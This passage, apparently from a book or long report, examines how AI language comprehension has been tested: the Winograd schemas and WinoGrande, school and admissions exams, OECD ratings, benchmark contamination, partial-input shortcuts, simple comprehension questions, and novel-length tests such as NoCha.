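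Several researchers doubted this from the start. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that clever engineers would find brute-force ways to solve this one narrow problem "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". That April, the language researcher Ed Hovy predicted that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably do it. In 2013, Charles Ortiz and others suggested requiring systems to explain their answers. The organisers decided against this because they had no clear way to mark an explanation.

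### From chance to 90%

Davis wrote most of the original schemas in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour. The standard set, WSC273, has only 273 sentences, which is enough to tell a person from a system that guesses, but too few to distinguish two systems that perform similarly.

The only contest took place in 2016. Its first round had 60 pronoun problems taken from existing texts, without twins, and the best of the six systems scored 58%. NYU's web page *The Winograd Schema Challenge* records that the organisers awarded no prizes and did not hold the second round. Most entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples.

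Scores on WSC273 then rose quickly:

| Year | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules with web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Several language models combined | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, with no training on such items | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no training on such items | 88.3% |

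In a 2015 study, people scored 92.1% on 143 of the schemas. Hovy's forecast also came true, since Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the BERT system in the table.

### WinoGrande and its filter

The system that reached 90.1% had trained on a dataset meant to make the test harder. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, suspected that even expert authors leave accidental patterns in their items, because they fall into habits without noticing. They collected far more items than experts could write and had a program remove those that simple statistics could solve. The procedure was as follows:

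1. Online workers wrote pairs of twins, each including a word from a randomly assigned how-to article so that the topics would vary. This produced about 77,000 questions.
2. Three other workers checked each question. The team kept it if most of them answered correctly, they found it unambiguous, and the words around the blank did not give the answer away. About 53,000 questions survived.
3. The team trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of these and then discarded the 6,000. They used the trained model to turn each remaining question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
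4. They trained 64 simple classifiers on the embeddings, each on a different random set of 10,000 questions. Each classifier then predicted the answers to the questions it had not seen.
5. They scored each question by the share of these predictions that were right. From the questions scoring at least 75%, they removed the 500 with the highest scores.
6. They repeated steps 4 and 5 until fewer than 500 questions qualified for removal in a round. This left 12,282.

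In one removed pair, a monkey loved some balls and ignored some blocks, and the reason given was that "them" were things he found exciting in one sentence and dull in the other. The pleasant word goes with what he loved and the unpleasant word with what he ignored, so matching the tone is enough to work out what "them" refers to. The filter kept a pair in which Robert woke at nine and Samuel woke at six, so "he" had "less" time to get ready for school in one sentence and "more" in the other.

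The filter can also discard a reasonable question. It removed a pair of sentences in which William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones because "he" was very weak (in one version) or very strong (in the other). Tone gives the answer here too, but so does the common-sense fact that weak climbers stay on easy walls.

RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered questions, against 94.0% for the majority vote of three workers. It reached that score only after training on about 41,000 questions, most of which the filter had removed from the test. After training on 640, it scored 58.6%. When RoBERTa was given only the words around the blank, it scored 50%, which suggests that the filter had removed the simplest word associations. The comparison with older tests is less fair because the filter used RoBERTa's representations to choose which questions to remove.

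Kocijan and colleagues found that many of the remaining questions did not meet the original conditions. In one, a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths because the blank "were square". The answer is obvious because the tablecloths have already been described as square. The filter had also often removed only one twin from a pair. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that a third of the questions had lost their twin, while Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. Without the twin, a rule such as "choose the nearest noun" may score above 50%.

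Models soon scored highly on WinoGrande too. A system called UNICORN, trained on WinoGrande and several other common-sense datasets, reached about 91%. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4, which was given only a few examples in its prompt. Researchers still use the dataset, and a 2025 definition of AGI uses a WinoGrande score as one of its thresholds.

### Why the scores rose

In *Back to Square One* (2021), Elazar, Zhang and colleagues attributed the apparent progress to lenient scoring, remaining artefacts, and knowledge gained from large training sets. They trained RoBERTa on WinoGrande again and changed the scoring and the input.

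They gave credit only if the model got both twins right, which lowers the chance score from 50% to 25%. They also tested models on sentences with the two nouns removed, or on only the part with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large". As with the hypothesis-only models, a score above chance on these inputs suggests that the model is using some other clue.

| What the model received | WSC, each sentence | WSC, both twins | WinoGrande, each sentence | WinoGrande, both twins |
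|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| Both nouns removed | 60.7% | 40.4% | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% | 53.1% | 22.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The percentages in the first row, for the original schemas, correspond to 28 wrong answers in 272 sentences and 28 failed pairs out of 136. Each failed pair therefore contained exactly one mistake, which means that the model chose the same noun for both twins even though the crucial word had changed. This happened in about a fifth of the schemas. Scoring each sentence separately had given the model half credit for those pairs.

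Even so, RoBERTa's 79.4% is far above the 25% expected from guessing. People would also lose points under twin scoring. If they get 92.1% of single sentences right, they must get between about 84% and 92% of pairs right, depending on how their mistakes are spread. Twin scoring still widens the gap between RoBERTa and people.

Word associations explain some of the success. Trichelair and colleagues had already identified 37 sentences in WSC273 that simple associations could solve. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs more than trees. But when Elazar and colleagues left those sentences out, RoBERTa's score fell only from 89.7% to 89.5%. The model still got 34.4% of the remaining pairs right with both nouns missing, so those sentences must have contained subtler clues.

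Some items had also leaked into training data. The trophy sentence appears on many websites, and Elazar and colleagues found two of those pages in a web archive that was reportedly the source of RoBERTa's training text. This may be why the model solved the trophy pair even from fragments. GPT-3's training text also included some of the schemas. But leaks cannot explain every high score, because the test items in GLUE's WNLI came from an unreleased collection, and the best system scored 89.0% on them in June 2019.

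Elazar and colleagues also tested what the models had learned before training on WinoGrande. They replaced the pronoun with the right noun and had each model choose the missing word, such as "large" or "small" in "the trophy is too ____". No model got more than 21% of the WinoGrande pairs right, which is below chance, but on the original schemas RoBERTa got 48% and a similar model, ALBERT, got 58%. Elazar and colleagues gave more weight to WinoGrande because it has fewer artefacts, and concluded that the models performed at random. That conclusion is too strong for the original schemas, where the better models stayed well above chance even without the 37 easy sentences.

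Elazar and colleagues argued that training on thousands of similar items is a poor way to acquire common sense, because there are too many everyday facts to cover. A model may learn from a WinoGrande item about a steel building that steel is hard, which helps with a schema about a steel ball crashing through a table, but it learns nothing about styrofoam from that item. In their experiments, most models improved slowly as the training set grew, but the share of pairs ALBERT solved rose from 17% to 53% after only 2,000 examples. They allowed that such a model might already have had the knowledge and only needed practice in applying it.

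That possibility is the best argument for real progress, and later results support it. GPT-3 scored 77.7% on WinoGrande with at most a few dozen examples, and GPT-4 scored 87.5%, also without special training. Training on WinoGrande also improved performance on other tasks. RoBERTa's accuracy on COPA, the SuperGLUE task about causes and effects, rose from 86.4% to 90.6% when it trained on WinoGrande first. Sakaguchi and colleagues welcomed this but warned that the datasets might share biases.

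### Pronouns in ordinary text

If Winograd schemas are the hardest pronoun problems, a system that solves them should also resolve ordinary pronouns easily. Porada's doctoral thesis at McGill University, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2025), examined this assumption. It builds partly on *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, a 2024 paper Porada wrote with Jackie Cheung.

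Porada and Cheung prompted language models such as Llama 3.1 to say what a pronoun in a passage referred to. They compared the answers with those of specialised systems built only to find which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. The prompted models did well on Winograd items but were less accurate than the specialised systems on some pronouns in ordinary text. Porada and Cheung also got higher scores by combining the two kinds of system, which makes sense if each is good at cases that the other gets wrong.

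A Winograd schema is short and names both candidates for what the pronoun refers to, so the only difficulty is the knowledge of the world needed to choose between them. In ordinary text, a pronoun may have many candidates spread over several sentences, or none at all, as in "I hiked for an hour and it tired me out", an example from Kocijan and colleagues.

The comparison may somewhat favour the specialised systems. Porada points out that datasets define coreference, the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing, in different and sometimes conflicting ways. A system trained on one dataset can learn its conventions, while a prompted model has to infer them from the prompt and a few examples. Some of the language models' errors could therefore be disagreements about labelling. But Porada also reports that models often failed to generalise as a person would when test conditions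 changed slightly, and labelling conventions are less likely to explain that.

### A flawed test or a moved bar

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but failed as a test of common sense. They thought the main mistake was assuming that machines would have to solve the problem the way people do. They also admitted that the schemas covered too little: only one involved reasoning about what somebody knows of another person's beliefs, and hardly any touched on crafts or farming. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) draws a similar lesson, that systems could exploit weaknesses in the test without human-level intelligence.

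Researchers arguably changed the standard once systems met it. The challenge's proponents had explained why the task required common sense and what success would mean, but they withdrew that explanation when systems succeeded. If every test is discredited once a machine passes it, no result can count as progress. Some of the reasoning in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* is open to this objection. The paper states that UNICORN reached human-level accuracy on WinoGrande despite little progress in common-sense reasoning, but whether there had been progress is the question in dispute.

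Two facts weaken the charge. Hofstadter, Hovy and Ortiz raised their objections years before any system did well, so they did not invent them afterwards as excuses. RoBERTa, which set the record in 2019, also did not pass the test as its designers intended it. They wanted to test programs that could already work out pronouns in general, so they saw no point in training a program on Winograd schemas specifically. RoBERTa had trained on about 40,000 similar items and still fell short of the 92% to 96% that people usually score.

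A fair test of whether critics are correcting a flawed benchmark or just raising the standard is whether they have evidence besides the fact that a machine passed. Elazar and colleagues had such evidence, as did Porada and Cheung. The model Elazar and colleagues tested answered from fragments and often ignored the word that should have changed its answer. For the systems of 2019, the evidence favours the view that the test was flawed. The case is weaker for GPT-4 and its successors, which did not need thousands of practice items. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis by Elazar and colleagues does not cover models that succeed without such training. Showing that these later models lack common sense would require newer evidence than the failures of RoBERTa.

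The value of a pass can also change while the questions stay the same. In 2012, *f* (the share of systems without understanding that pass anyway) was probably close to zero on the Winograd schemas, because no program could exploit subtle patterns in billions of words. The designers checked their items against the shortcuts they knew, such as counting search results, but could not check them against methods not yet invented.

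## Reading exams written for people

While the designers of the Winograd schemas tried to foresee how a machine might cheat, other researchers turned to exams that teachers had already written for people. Many people had taken these exams, so researchers could compare a machine's score with theirs. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored higher than about 99% of people on the verbal section of the GRE, an exam for applicants to American graduate schools. Within a year, another team found that GPT-4 got about one in six very simple questions wrong, such as whether Mary deceived Lucy if "Lucy was deceived by Mary".

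### The case for school exams

In *My Computer Is an Honor Student — But How Intelligent Is It?* (2016), Clark and Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI argued that standardised tests should be a key part of any measure of AI. They wanted a test that was easy to mark, ranged from easy to hard, and was difficult to game. They used science and maths exams for pupils aged 6 to 18, and required a system to take each exam exactly as written.

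They preferred exams to purpose-built tests such as the Winograd schemas partly because exam questions are so varied that no simple shortcut is likely to answer them all. They also thought that people who invent common-sense questions tend to cover only what they themselves consider common sense.

One question for nine- and ten-year-olds asks which surface is best for a roller-skate race: gravel, sand, blacktop or grass. A pupil picks blacktop because skates need a smooth surface. A system that counts which words occur together gets this wrong, because "grass" often appears near "race" and "sand" near "surface".

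Ernest Davis, one of the designers of the Winograd challenge, objected in 2014 that examiners write for people and so leave out what everyone knows. For example, no exam asks whether you can fit a watermelon into a bag by folding it. Clark and Etzioni replied that exam questions often require such knowledge indirectly. In one question, a student puts a plant near a sunny window and an identical plant in a dark room, and pupils must say what the experiment tests. To answer "light", they need to know that a plant is near the window after someone puts it there, and that a dark room has no light.

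That reply shows what a person would use to answer the question, but a machine might answer it another way, as happened with the Winograd schemas. Clark and Etzioni accepted that a search engine could answer some of the questions, but in their experience it failed on many others. Their system, Aristo, scored 75% on fourth-grade science exams and 41% on twelfth-grade ones, counting only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. By 2019 it had scored above 90% at eighth grade, largely because its makers had added language models such as BERT.

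Clark and Etzioni had anticipated the claim that existing methods would be enough, given more data and computing power. They wrote that this would be "a startling result" in itself. They thought a computer that passed such tests would not necessarily be intelligent, but would have several of the skills people associate with intelligence.

### English exams from Chinese schools

*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) was the largest early collection of reading exams. It contains 27,933 passages and 97,687 multiple-choice questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Teachers wrote the questions to test how well pupils understood a text. The four answer options did not have to use the passage's wording, so a system could not just copy a piece of the passage.

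In one passage, a girl called Alice hands a letter back to the mailman and says she cannot afford the postage. A stranger pays for her. She then tells him she didn't need the letter, because she had already learned from marks on the envelope that her fiancé was well and had found work. The pupil must say why she gave it back. One option, that she had no money, repeats her own words. The right answer is that she already knew what was in the letter.

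Lai and colleagues had online workers sort 500 of the questions by what a reader has to do to answer them, and compared the results with earlier figures for SQuAD.

| What the question requires | RACE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 15.8% | 39.8% |
| Recognising a paraphrase | 19.2% | 34.3% |
| Reasoning from one sentence | 33.4% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning from several sentences | 25.8% | 11.9% |
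| Nothing would do, because the question is ambiguous or unanswerable | 5.8% | 5.4% |

Guessing would score about 25%. The best system of 2017 scored 44.1%, and the workers scored 73.3%. Lai and colleagues also gave a "ceiling" for people of 94.5%, which is the share of questions they judged valid. This could easily be mistaken for a human score, but they did not test any readers who reached it.

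Systems passed the workers' score on RACE within two years. In 2019 RoBERTa scored 83.2% and ALBERT 89.4%. Both had trained on about 88,000 RACE questions, far more practice than any pupil gets. GPT-3, which had no such training, scored only 46.8% on the high-school questions in 2020. GPT-3 also differed in design, so practice may not explain the whole gap, but the gap suggests that a system at the time could score high on RACE without having a general ability to take reading exams.

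### The SAT, GRE and LSAT

OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for exams. The company's technical report of March 2023 gave GPT-4's scores on the SAT and GRE, which American universities use in admissions, and on the LSAT, the law school admission exam. A score's percentile is the share of human test takers who score lower.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, reading and writing (out of 800) | 670, 87th percentile | 710, 93rd percentile |
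| GRE, verbal (out of 170) | 154, 63rd percentile | 169, 99th percentile |
| LSAT (out of 180) | 149, 40th percentile | 163, 88th percentile |

All three of these scores measure more than reading. The SAT score also covers correcting grammar in other people's writing, the GRE section also tests vocabulary, and the LSAT of the time had a section of logic puzzles. Still, a large part of each exam consists of difficult passages with questions about what the writer says, implies or assumes. GPT-4's results are much better evidence of general skill than ALBERT's score on RACE, because the same model took all three exams without special preparation.

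These exams are also outdated as benchmarks. GPT-4 scored one point below the maximum on the GRE verbal section, so that section cannot measure how much better the models of 2025 and 2026 are.

### The OECD's literacy test

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has used its own exam to track progress in AI. Its Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) tests how well people aged 16 to 65 can read everyday texts and work with numbers. In 2016 and 2021, the OECD asked 11 computer scientists to judge which of the questions AI could answer. It asked them to assume that developers could spend up to a year and a million dollars adapting existing methods to the test.

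Experts' judgements implied that AI could answer about 55% of the literacy questions in 2016 and about 80% in 2021. This method avoids some problems with benchmarks because no AI system sees the questions and they don't have to be published. But it measures what experts believe AI can do. A system that needs a year of preparation for one test would also be weak evidence of general intelligence.

In 2025 the OECD published a broader set of ratings, the AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI from level 1 to level 5 in nine areas, including language. The OECD developed them over five years; 32 experts wrote the technical report and another 25 reviewed it. The OECD intends them as a step toward what its *From PISA to AI* calls "a PISA for AI", after its test of 15-year-olds.

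Level 5 on the OECD's scale means that AI can do everything the human ability involves. To be rated at a given level, a system must consistently and reliably have most of the capabilities described there. According to *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, a report from the civil-society project CADE, models such as GPT-4o are at level 3 for language.

An earlier model in the same series had beaten 99% of people on the GRE's verbal section. The middling rating doesn't contradict that result, because the exam compares a model with people on one set of questions, while the OECD's scale compares it with everything people can do with language. The ratings describe systems as of November 2024 and leave out nearly two years of newer models.

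### What an exam leaves out

An exam score is informative about a person partly because abilities tend to go together in people. Someone who can follow the LSAT's dense passages can almost certainly follow a simple sentence, and will probably give the same answer to the same question ten minutes later. Examiners have no reason to check these things because they know them from long experience with people, but a machine may combine strengths and weaknesses in ways that people don't.

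Oddly, GPT-4 scored higher on an American maths competition for older pupils than on the version for younger ones. It scored 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12 but 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, which is for pupils up to tenth grade. A pupil who guessed every answer on the AMC 10 would also score 30 on average. On the maths section of the SAT, which is much easier than the AMC 10, GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800, better than about 89% of test takers.

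Davis had this worry about exams, and Clark and Etzioni answered only part of it. Even if exam questions require a good deal of common sense from a person, a good score does not show that a machine can do the easy things that examiners leave out. For example, Bean and colleagues note that exams seldom repeat a question in different wordings, because people would give the same answer each time, but small changes of wording can change a model's answer. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 38.2% used human exams or other existing sources.

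Exams are still useful for testing machines. A model that passes the LSAT can answer LSAT questions, which is a considerable skill. But a law school draws further conclusions about an applicant from the score, and those depend on facts about people. To draw similar conclusions about models, researchers would have to establish the corresponding facts about them. Some have since tried to do so by comparing many models across many tests.

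### Has the model seen the exam?

Exams for people are especially prone to contamination, because teachers and pupils post old questions and answers online. Lai and colleagues took RACE from three free public websites, so copies of its questions were on the web before the dataset existed.

To check whether GPT-4 had been trained on exam questions, OpenAI searched the training text for three random 50-character strings from each question. It then recalculated each exam score without the questions it had found and reported the lower of the two scores. This check requires access to the training data, and it misses reworded questions. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions. The model scored about as well as GPT-4, although string searches did not detect the reworded questions.

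If a model has memorised a test, it should do worse on new questions of the same difficulty. In 2024 a team at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new school maths problems to match a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models' scores dropped very little. Matching the difficulty of the old questions is hard, and probably harder for reading passages than for arithmetic.

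One way to check whether a model has already seen a benchmark is to ask it for text it should not know. Golchin and Surdeanu gave GPT-4 the name of a dataset and the first part of an item, and asked for the rest. They concluded in 2023 that it had seen several datasets, including WNLI, the Winograd task in GLUE. Another team hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4 filled in the exact wording 57% of the time. This is strong evidence that it had seen the questions, because an examiner can usually choose almost any wrong answer.

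To test whether models had memorized benchmark questions, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models questions with all four options either left blank or replaced with the right answer, and asked for the correct letter. A model could beat chance only if it remembered the question. The models rarely beat chance, though this method would miss a model that had learned the answer without the letter.

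Contamination is real, but its effect varies considerably between models and tests. A model that has seen a question might have been able to answer it anyway. It is safest to assume that an exam score based on public questions may be somewhat too high, and that nobody outside the company that built the model can say by how much.

### Choosing an answer without the question

Balepur and colleagues mainly studied a different problem, whether models could pick the correct answer from the four options without seeing the question. They used MMLU; ARC, a set of school science questions that Clark and others compiled in 2018; and HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description. None of these is a reading exam, but they have the same format as RACE.

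In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the models did significantly better than they would have by always picking the most common letter. The largest gap was on HellaSwag, where Meta's Llama 2 scored 58.5% without the question, compared with about 25% for guessing. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a machine wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style could have revealed some of the answers.

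This resembles the partial-input baselines for SQuAD and the inference datasets, but the earlier systems had trained on thousands of items with part of the input missing, while these models saw between 5 and 25 examples.

Balepur and colleagues had found little sign of memorisation, so they tested whether individual options gave away the answer. They had the models judge each option on its own. On ARC and MMLU, this was less accurate than showing all four together, so the models were apparently comparing the options. For example, if three of four numbers are odd, a test taker might guess that the even one is correct.

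Balepur and colleagues also had the models guess the missing question and then answer it. For ARC, they examined 43 cases in which Llama 2 reached the right answer through a guessed question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of those cases, the guessed question had the same meaning as the original. When Llama 2 gave a wrong answer, its question never matched the original. Guessing the question explained only part of the models' success, and the researchers thought shortcuts could account for the rest.

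Working out a question from its possible answers takes knowledge and reasoning, and people do it too. In 1990 the psychologist Stuart Katz and others gave students SAT reading questions without the passages. The students scored well above chance, and those with higher verbal SAT scores did better. One question about the Alice passage asks who thought of using stamps, and anyone who has heard of Rowland Hill can pick his name without reading the story.

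Balepur and others found similar evidence in 2025 when they studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. When the models could not see the question, reasoning improved their scores in about half of the comparisons, and they often used it to work out what the question might have been.

An item that a clever test taker can answer without the passage is a bad test of reading. Answering it correctly may still count as evidence of a model's general intelligence, since drawing a sensible conclusion from incomplete information is part of being intelligent. For either purpose, a score of 65% means much less if the model can get 58% from the answer options alone.

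### Very simple questions

In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023), Dentella, Günther and colleagues tested comprehension with the kind of question that examiners leave out. The team included Gary Marcus, who had earlier criticised the claims about SQuAD. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about short texts with common verbs, no pronouns and no negation. One text reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the test taker must say whether Mary deceived Lucy.

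Researchers put each question to seven models six times, three times with no limit on the answer's length and three times with an instruction to answer in one word. Most of these tests took place in December 2023. The researchers also tested 400 people. As a group, the models did no better than chance, and they sometimes changed their answers when asked the same question again. People were right about 90% of the time and almost never changed their answers.

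The mistakes could be strange. Given the sentence "John read to himself, Anthony and Franck", Google's Gemini did not answer whether anyone had read to Franck. It replied at length that it lacked information such as what John was reading. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models did not really understand language.

The models' scores varied widely, so the group average does not show what the best can do. GPT-4 was right 83% of the time, Llama 2 and Falcon scored 66%, and Google's Bard did worse than chance. Dentella and colleagues anticipated this objection, noting that 51 of the people had perfect scores and GPT-4 did not. But that compares one model with the best of 400 people.

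Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, argued that the study had been too generous to people and too hard on models. They considered the texts confusing and more like puzzles than ordinary sentences. About 40% of the questions were about actions that people usually return, such as kissing. If Mary kissed Alice, a reader may reasonably infer that Alice kissed Mary back, but the official answer to "Was Mary kissed?" was no. Both people and the weaker models made more mistakes on these questions. Goldberg and colleagues also re-marked the models' longer answers and judged 25% of the original marks wrong or ungenerous.

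They then gave the questions to 120 new participants, half of whom could not look back at the text once they saw the question. The table combines their results with those of a later study.

| Test taker | Right answers in English | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| People who could reread the text | 85% | Goldberg and colleagues |
| People who could not reread it | 73% | Goldberg and colleagues |
| GPT-4, one-word answers | 81% | Dentella and colleagues |
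| OpenAI's o1 | 100% | Goldberg and colleagues |
| People | 94% | Moskvina and colleagues |
| Grok-3 | 91% | Moskvina and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 82% | Moskvina and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | Moskvina and colleagues |

Goldberg and colleagues regard the version in which people can't reread the text as the more natural test of comprehension, and GPT-4 did better than people on it. However, a model has the whole text available while it answers, so the fairer comparison is with people who can reread, and GPT-4 did slightly worse than they did.

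The perfect score of o1, which reasons before it answers, matters more because it shows that the failures of 2023 were not a fixed limit of language models. Dentella and colleagues had put their questions online, so o1 may have seen them in training, but a model would hardly need to have seen such questions to work them out step by step.

For the later study, *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) translated the test into 11 more languages and compared three models with native speakers. Their group included two members of the original team. People did better than the models, except that GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian did about as well as people.

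The models did not do best in English, although most researchers would have expected them to. All three did worst in Japanese, scoring between 51% and 59% on a test where guessing would earn about 50%. The Japanese test was slightly easier than usual for people. Japanese speakers scored 98%, the highest human result in any of the 12 languages.

Unlike o1, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 do not reason at length before answering, and newer models have replaced all three, so these scores probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do. They are still good evidence against judging a model as an examiner would judge a person. GPT-4o could answer difficult questions on many subjects, and no educated Japanese speaker with that ability would score near chance on questions about who kissed whom.

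Some of the original team have also turned to grammar. *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, a 2025 article by Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's o3-mini-high accepted the sentence "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which linguists consider ill-formed. But Goldberg and colleagues found that ordinary people also tended to accept a similar sentence, "More people have been to Russia than I have". A model that makes this mistake therefore falls short of a linguist's standard but responds much as most people do.

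## Questions about whole novels and long documents

A text in SQuAD or RACE fits on a page, and a system can often answer a question about it by finding the sentence with the most similar words. That method works less well on a novel. Suppose a character lies in chapter 3, the author hints at her reason in chapter 10, and somebody exposes the lie in chapter 30. To explain why she lied, a reader has to connect all three scenes and revise an earlier opinion of her. A novel also contains many irrelevant sentences that share words with any given question.

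Critics of the older tests turned to long texts, and by 2024 several language models could process a whole book at once. Length alone doesn't make a test demanding, though, because the answer to a question may still be in a single sentence. Test makers also have to decide what a reader should have understood from the book.

### What a reader of a story should know

Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argued in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* that most test makers had not first decided what comprehension means. They compared researchers' continued search for questions that were hard for current systems to training as a sprinter by copying whatever gym exercises look difficult. They also pointed out, as Ernest Davis did in his objection to exams, that question writers leave out whatever seems obvious.

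They proposed to start from a list of what a reader should know, and drew one up for short stories from psychological research on what people keep track of as they read:

- **Place:** where people and things are at each point, and where events happen.
- **Time:** what happens, in what order, and how long each state of affairs lasts.
- **Cause:** how one event or state physically leads to another.
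- **Motive:** how characters' beliefs, desires and emotions lead them to act.

Their example is a story about a dog named Rover. It is raining. When Allie arrives, Rover runs out the door, barks when he feels the rain, and runs right back inside. A reader should know that Rover was in the yard when he barked and that it is still raining at the end, though the story states neither fact.

To explain Rover's motive, Dunietz and colleagues ask why he ran back inside rather than staying where he was. The answer is a chain of reasons: if he runs inside, he will be inside; things that are inside don't get rained on; and Rover would rather not get rained on, because most dogs dislike it. Some links come from the story and others from general knowledge, much as in the causal chains that the Yale program SAM built from its scripts.

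To test the idea, they wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about two stories from RACE. Each question had at least one variant that asked for the same information in different words. They gave the questions to XLNet, a 2019 language model that they had trained on RACE.

| Test and scoring | XLNet | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE's own questions | 82% | 73% (online workers, in the RACE study) | about 25% |
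| New questions, marked one by one | 37% | 96% | 15% |
| New questions, credit only if every variant is right | 20% | 93% | 4% |

The experiment was small, with two stories, one model and two colleagues as the human baseline. The question writers designed the wrong options to mislead a system that matches words. But those options rarely misled the two people, and the stories were of the kind that XLNet had been trained on. The result is good evidence that a system of that period could do well on a reading exam without being able to answer questions about where, when and why things happened in the stories.

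The list also partly answers the complaint by Raji and colleagues that a dataset is not a sample of anything definite, because someone who writes questions for every entry can at least say what the test covers. A full record of a novel's places, times, causes and motives would be enormous, so tests of whole books have to select from it.

### Marcus's novel test and the bet

In 2016, Gary Marcus imagined a machine answering questions about a new spy thriller. He later predicted, in an open letter to Elon Musk, that AI in 2029 would not be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters, conflicts and motivations. The prediction-market question *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* quotes him as saying that the key would be "going beyond the literal text". In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged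 Musk to a wager about the future of AI.

A version of the novel test is now part of a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, sets out the terms and lists ten tasks. The first is to follow a new film, and the second is to read new mainstream novels, without reviews, and answer questions about them in ways "that would be clear to ordinary people". Others include mastering almost any new video game within hours and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can do fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

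A panel of judges will decide. Developers may adapt a system to a task with modest resources (the suggested amount is a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work), but ten completely separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of the "general" in artificial general intelligence. Success with novels alone would not settle the bet, and an AI could win it for Brundage without passing the novel test.

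At one point, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning the bet, whose deadline is still more than a year away. Forecasters on a related Metaculus question gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030. The two questions have different deadlines and may have drawn different forecasters, but the figures fit a common view that machines will understand novels long before they can do most of what people do.

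Under the terms, the judges decide what "reliably" means and which questions to ask. This makes the test hard to game, but it produces no score that researchers could track from one model to the next.

### NoCha's pairs of claims

To score models, researchers need fixed questions about new novels. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a test, NoCha, short for "a novel challenge". Earlier tests used novels that were freely available online, as were summaries and essays about them. One test swapped the characters' names to disguise the novels, but when Karpinska and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo excerpts, it recognised the originals and identified the changes.

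They built and ran NoCha as follows:

1. They recruited 23 readers, 18 of them paid freelancers, who had read fiction published in 2023 or 2024. The final set has 63 such books and four classics, with an average length of about 98,500 words.
2. The readers wrote a true claim about each of a number of events or characters, then a false claim about the same thing. They also explained why the claims were true or false. In about 30% of the pairs, a model had produced one of the claims.
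3. Other people who had read the same books checked a sample of 152 claims and agreed with the official label on 148.
4. A model received the whole book and one claim. It had to explain its reasoning and then answer "true" or "false". It saw the other claim in the pair separately.
5. The model got credit only if it judged both claims correctly.

One pair of claims on the NoCha website is about the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that an expert named Nusis cannot work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. She fails because the supposed key is actually the cure for a poison. A reader who has understood this can judge both claims.

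If a system guesses by tossing a coin, it is equally likely to give any of four combinations of answers, and only one of them earns credit:

| Answer for the true claim | Answer for the false claim | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | yes |
| true | true | no |
| false | true | no |
| false | false | no |

The chance of passing by guessing is therefore 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%, the same as when Elazar and colleagues gave credit only for answering both Winograd twins correctly.

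The pairs also expose some right answers given for bad reasons. One model rejected the true claim about Nusis, wrongly stating that the key had not been found in a certain wooden chest. It also rejected the false claim, which mentions the same chest, but did not object to that detail. The model would have earned half the points for this pair if each claim had been marked separately.

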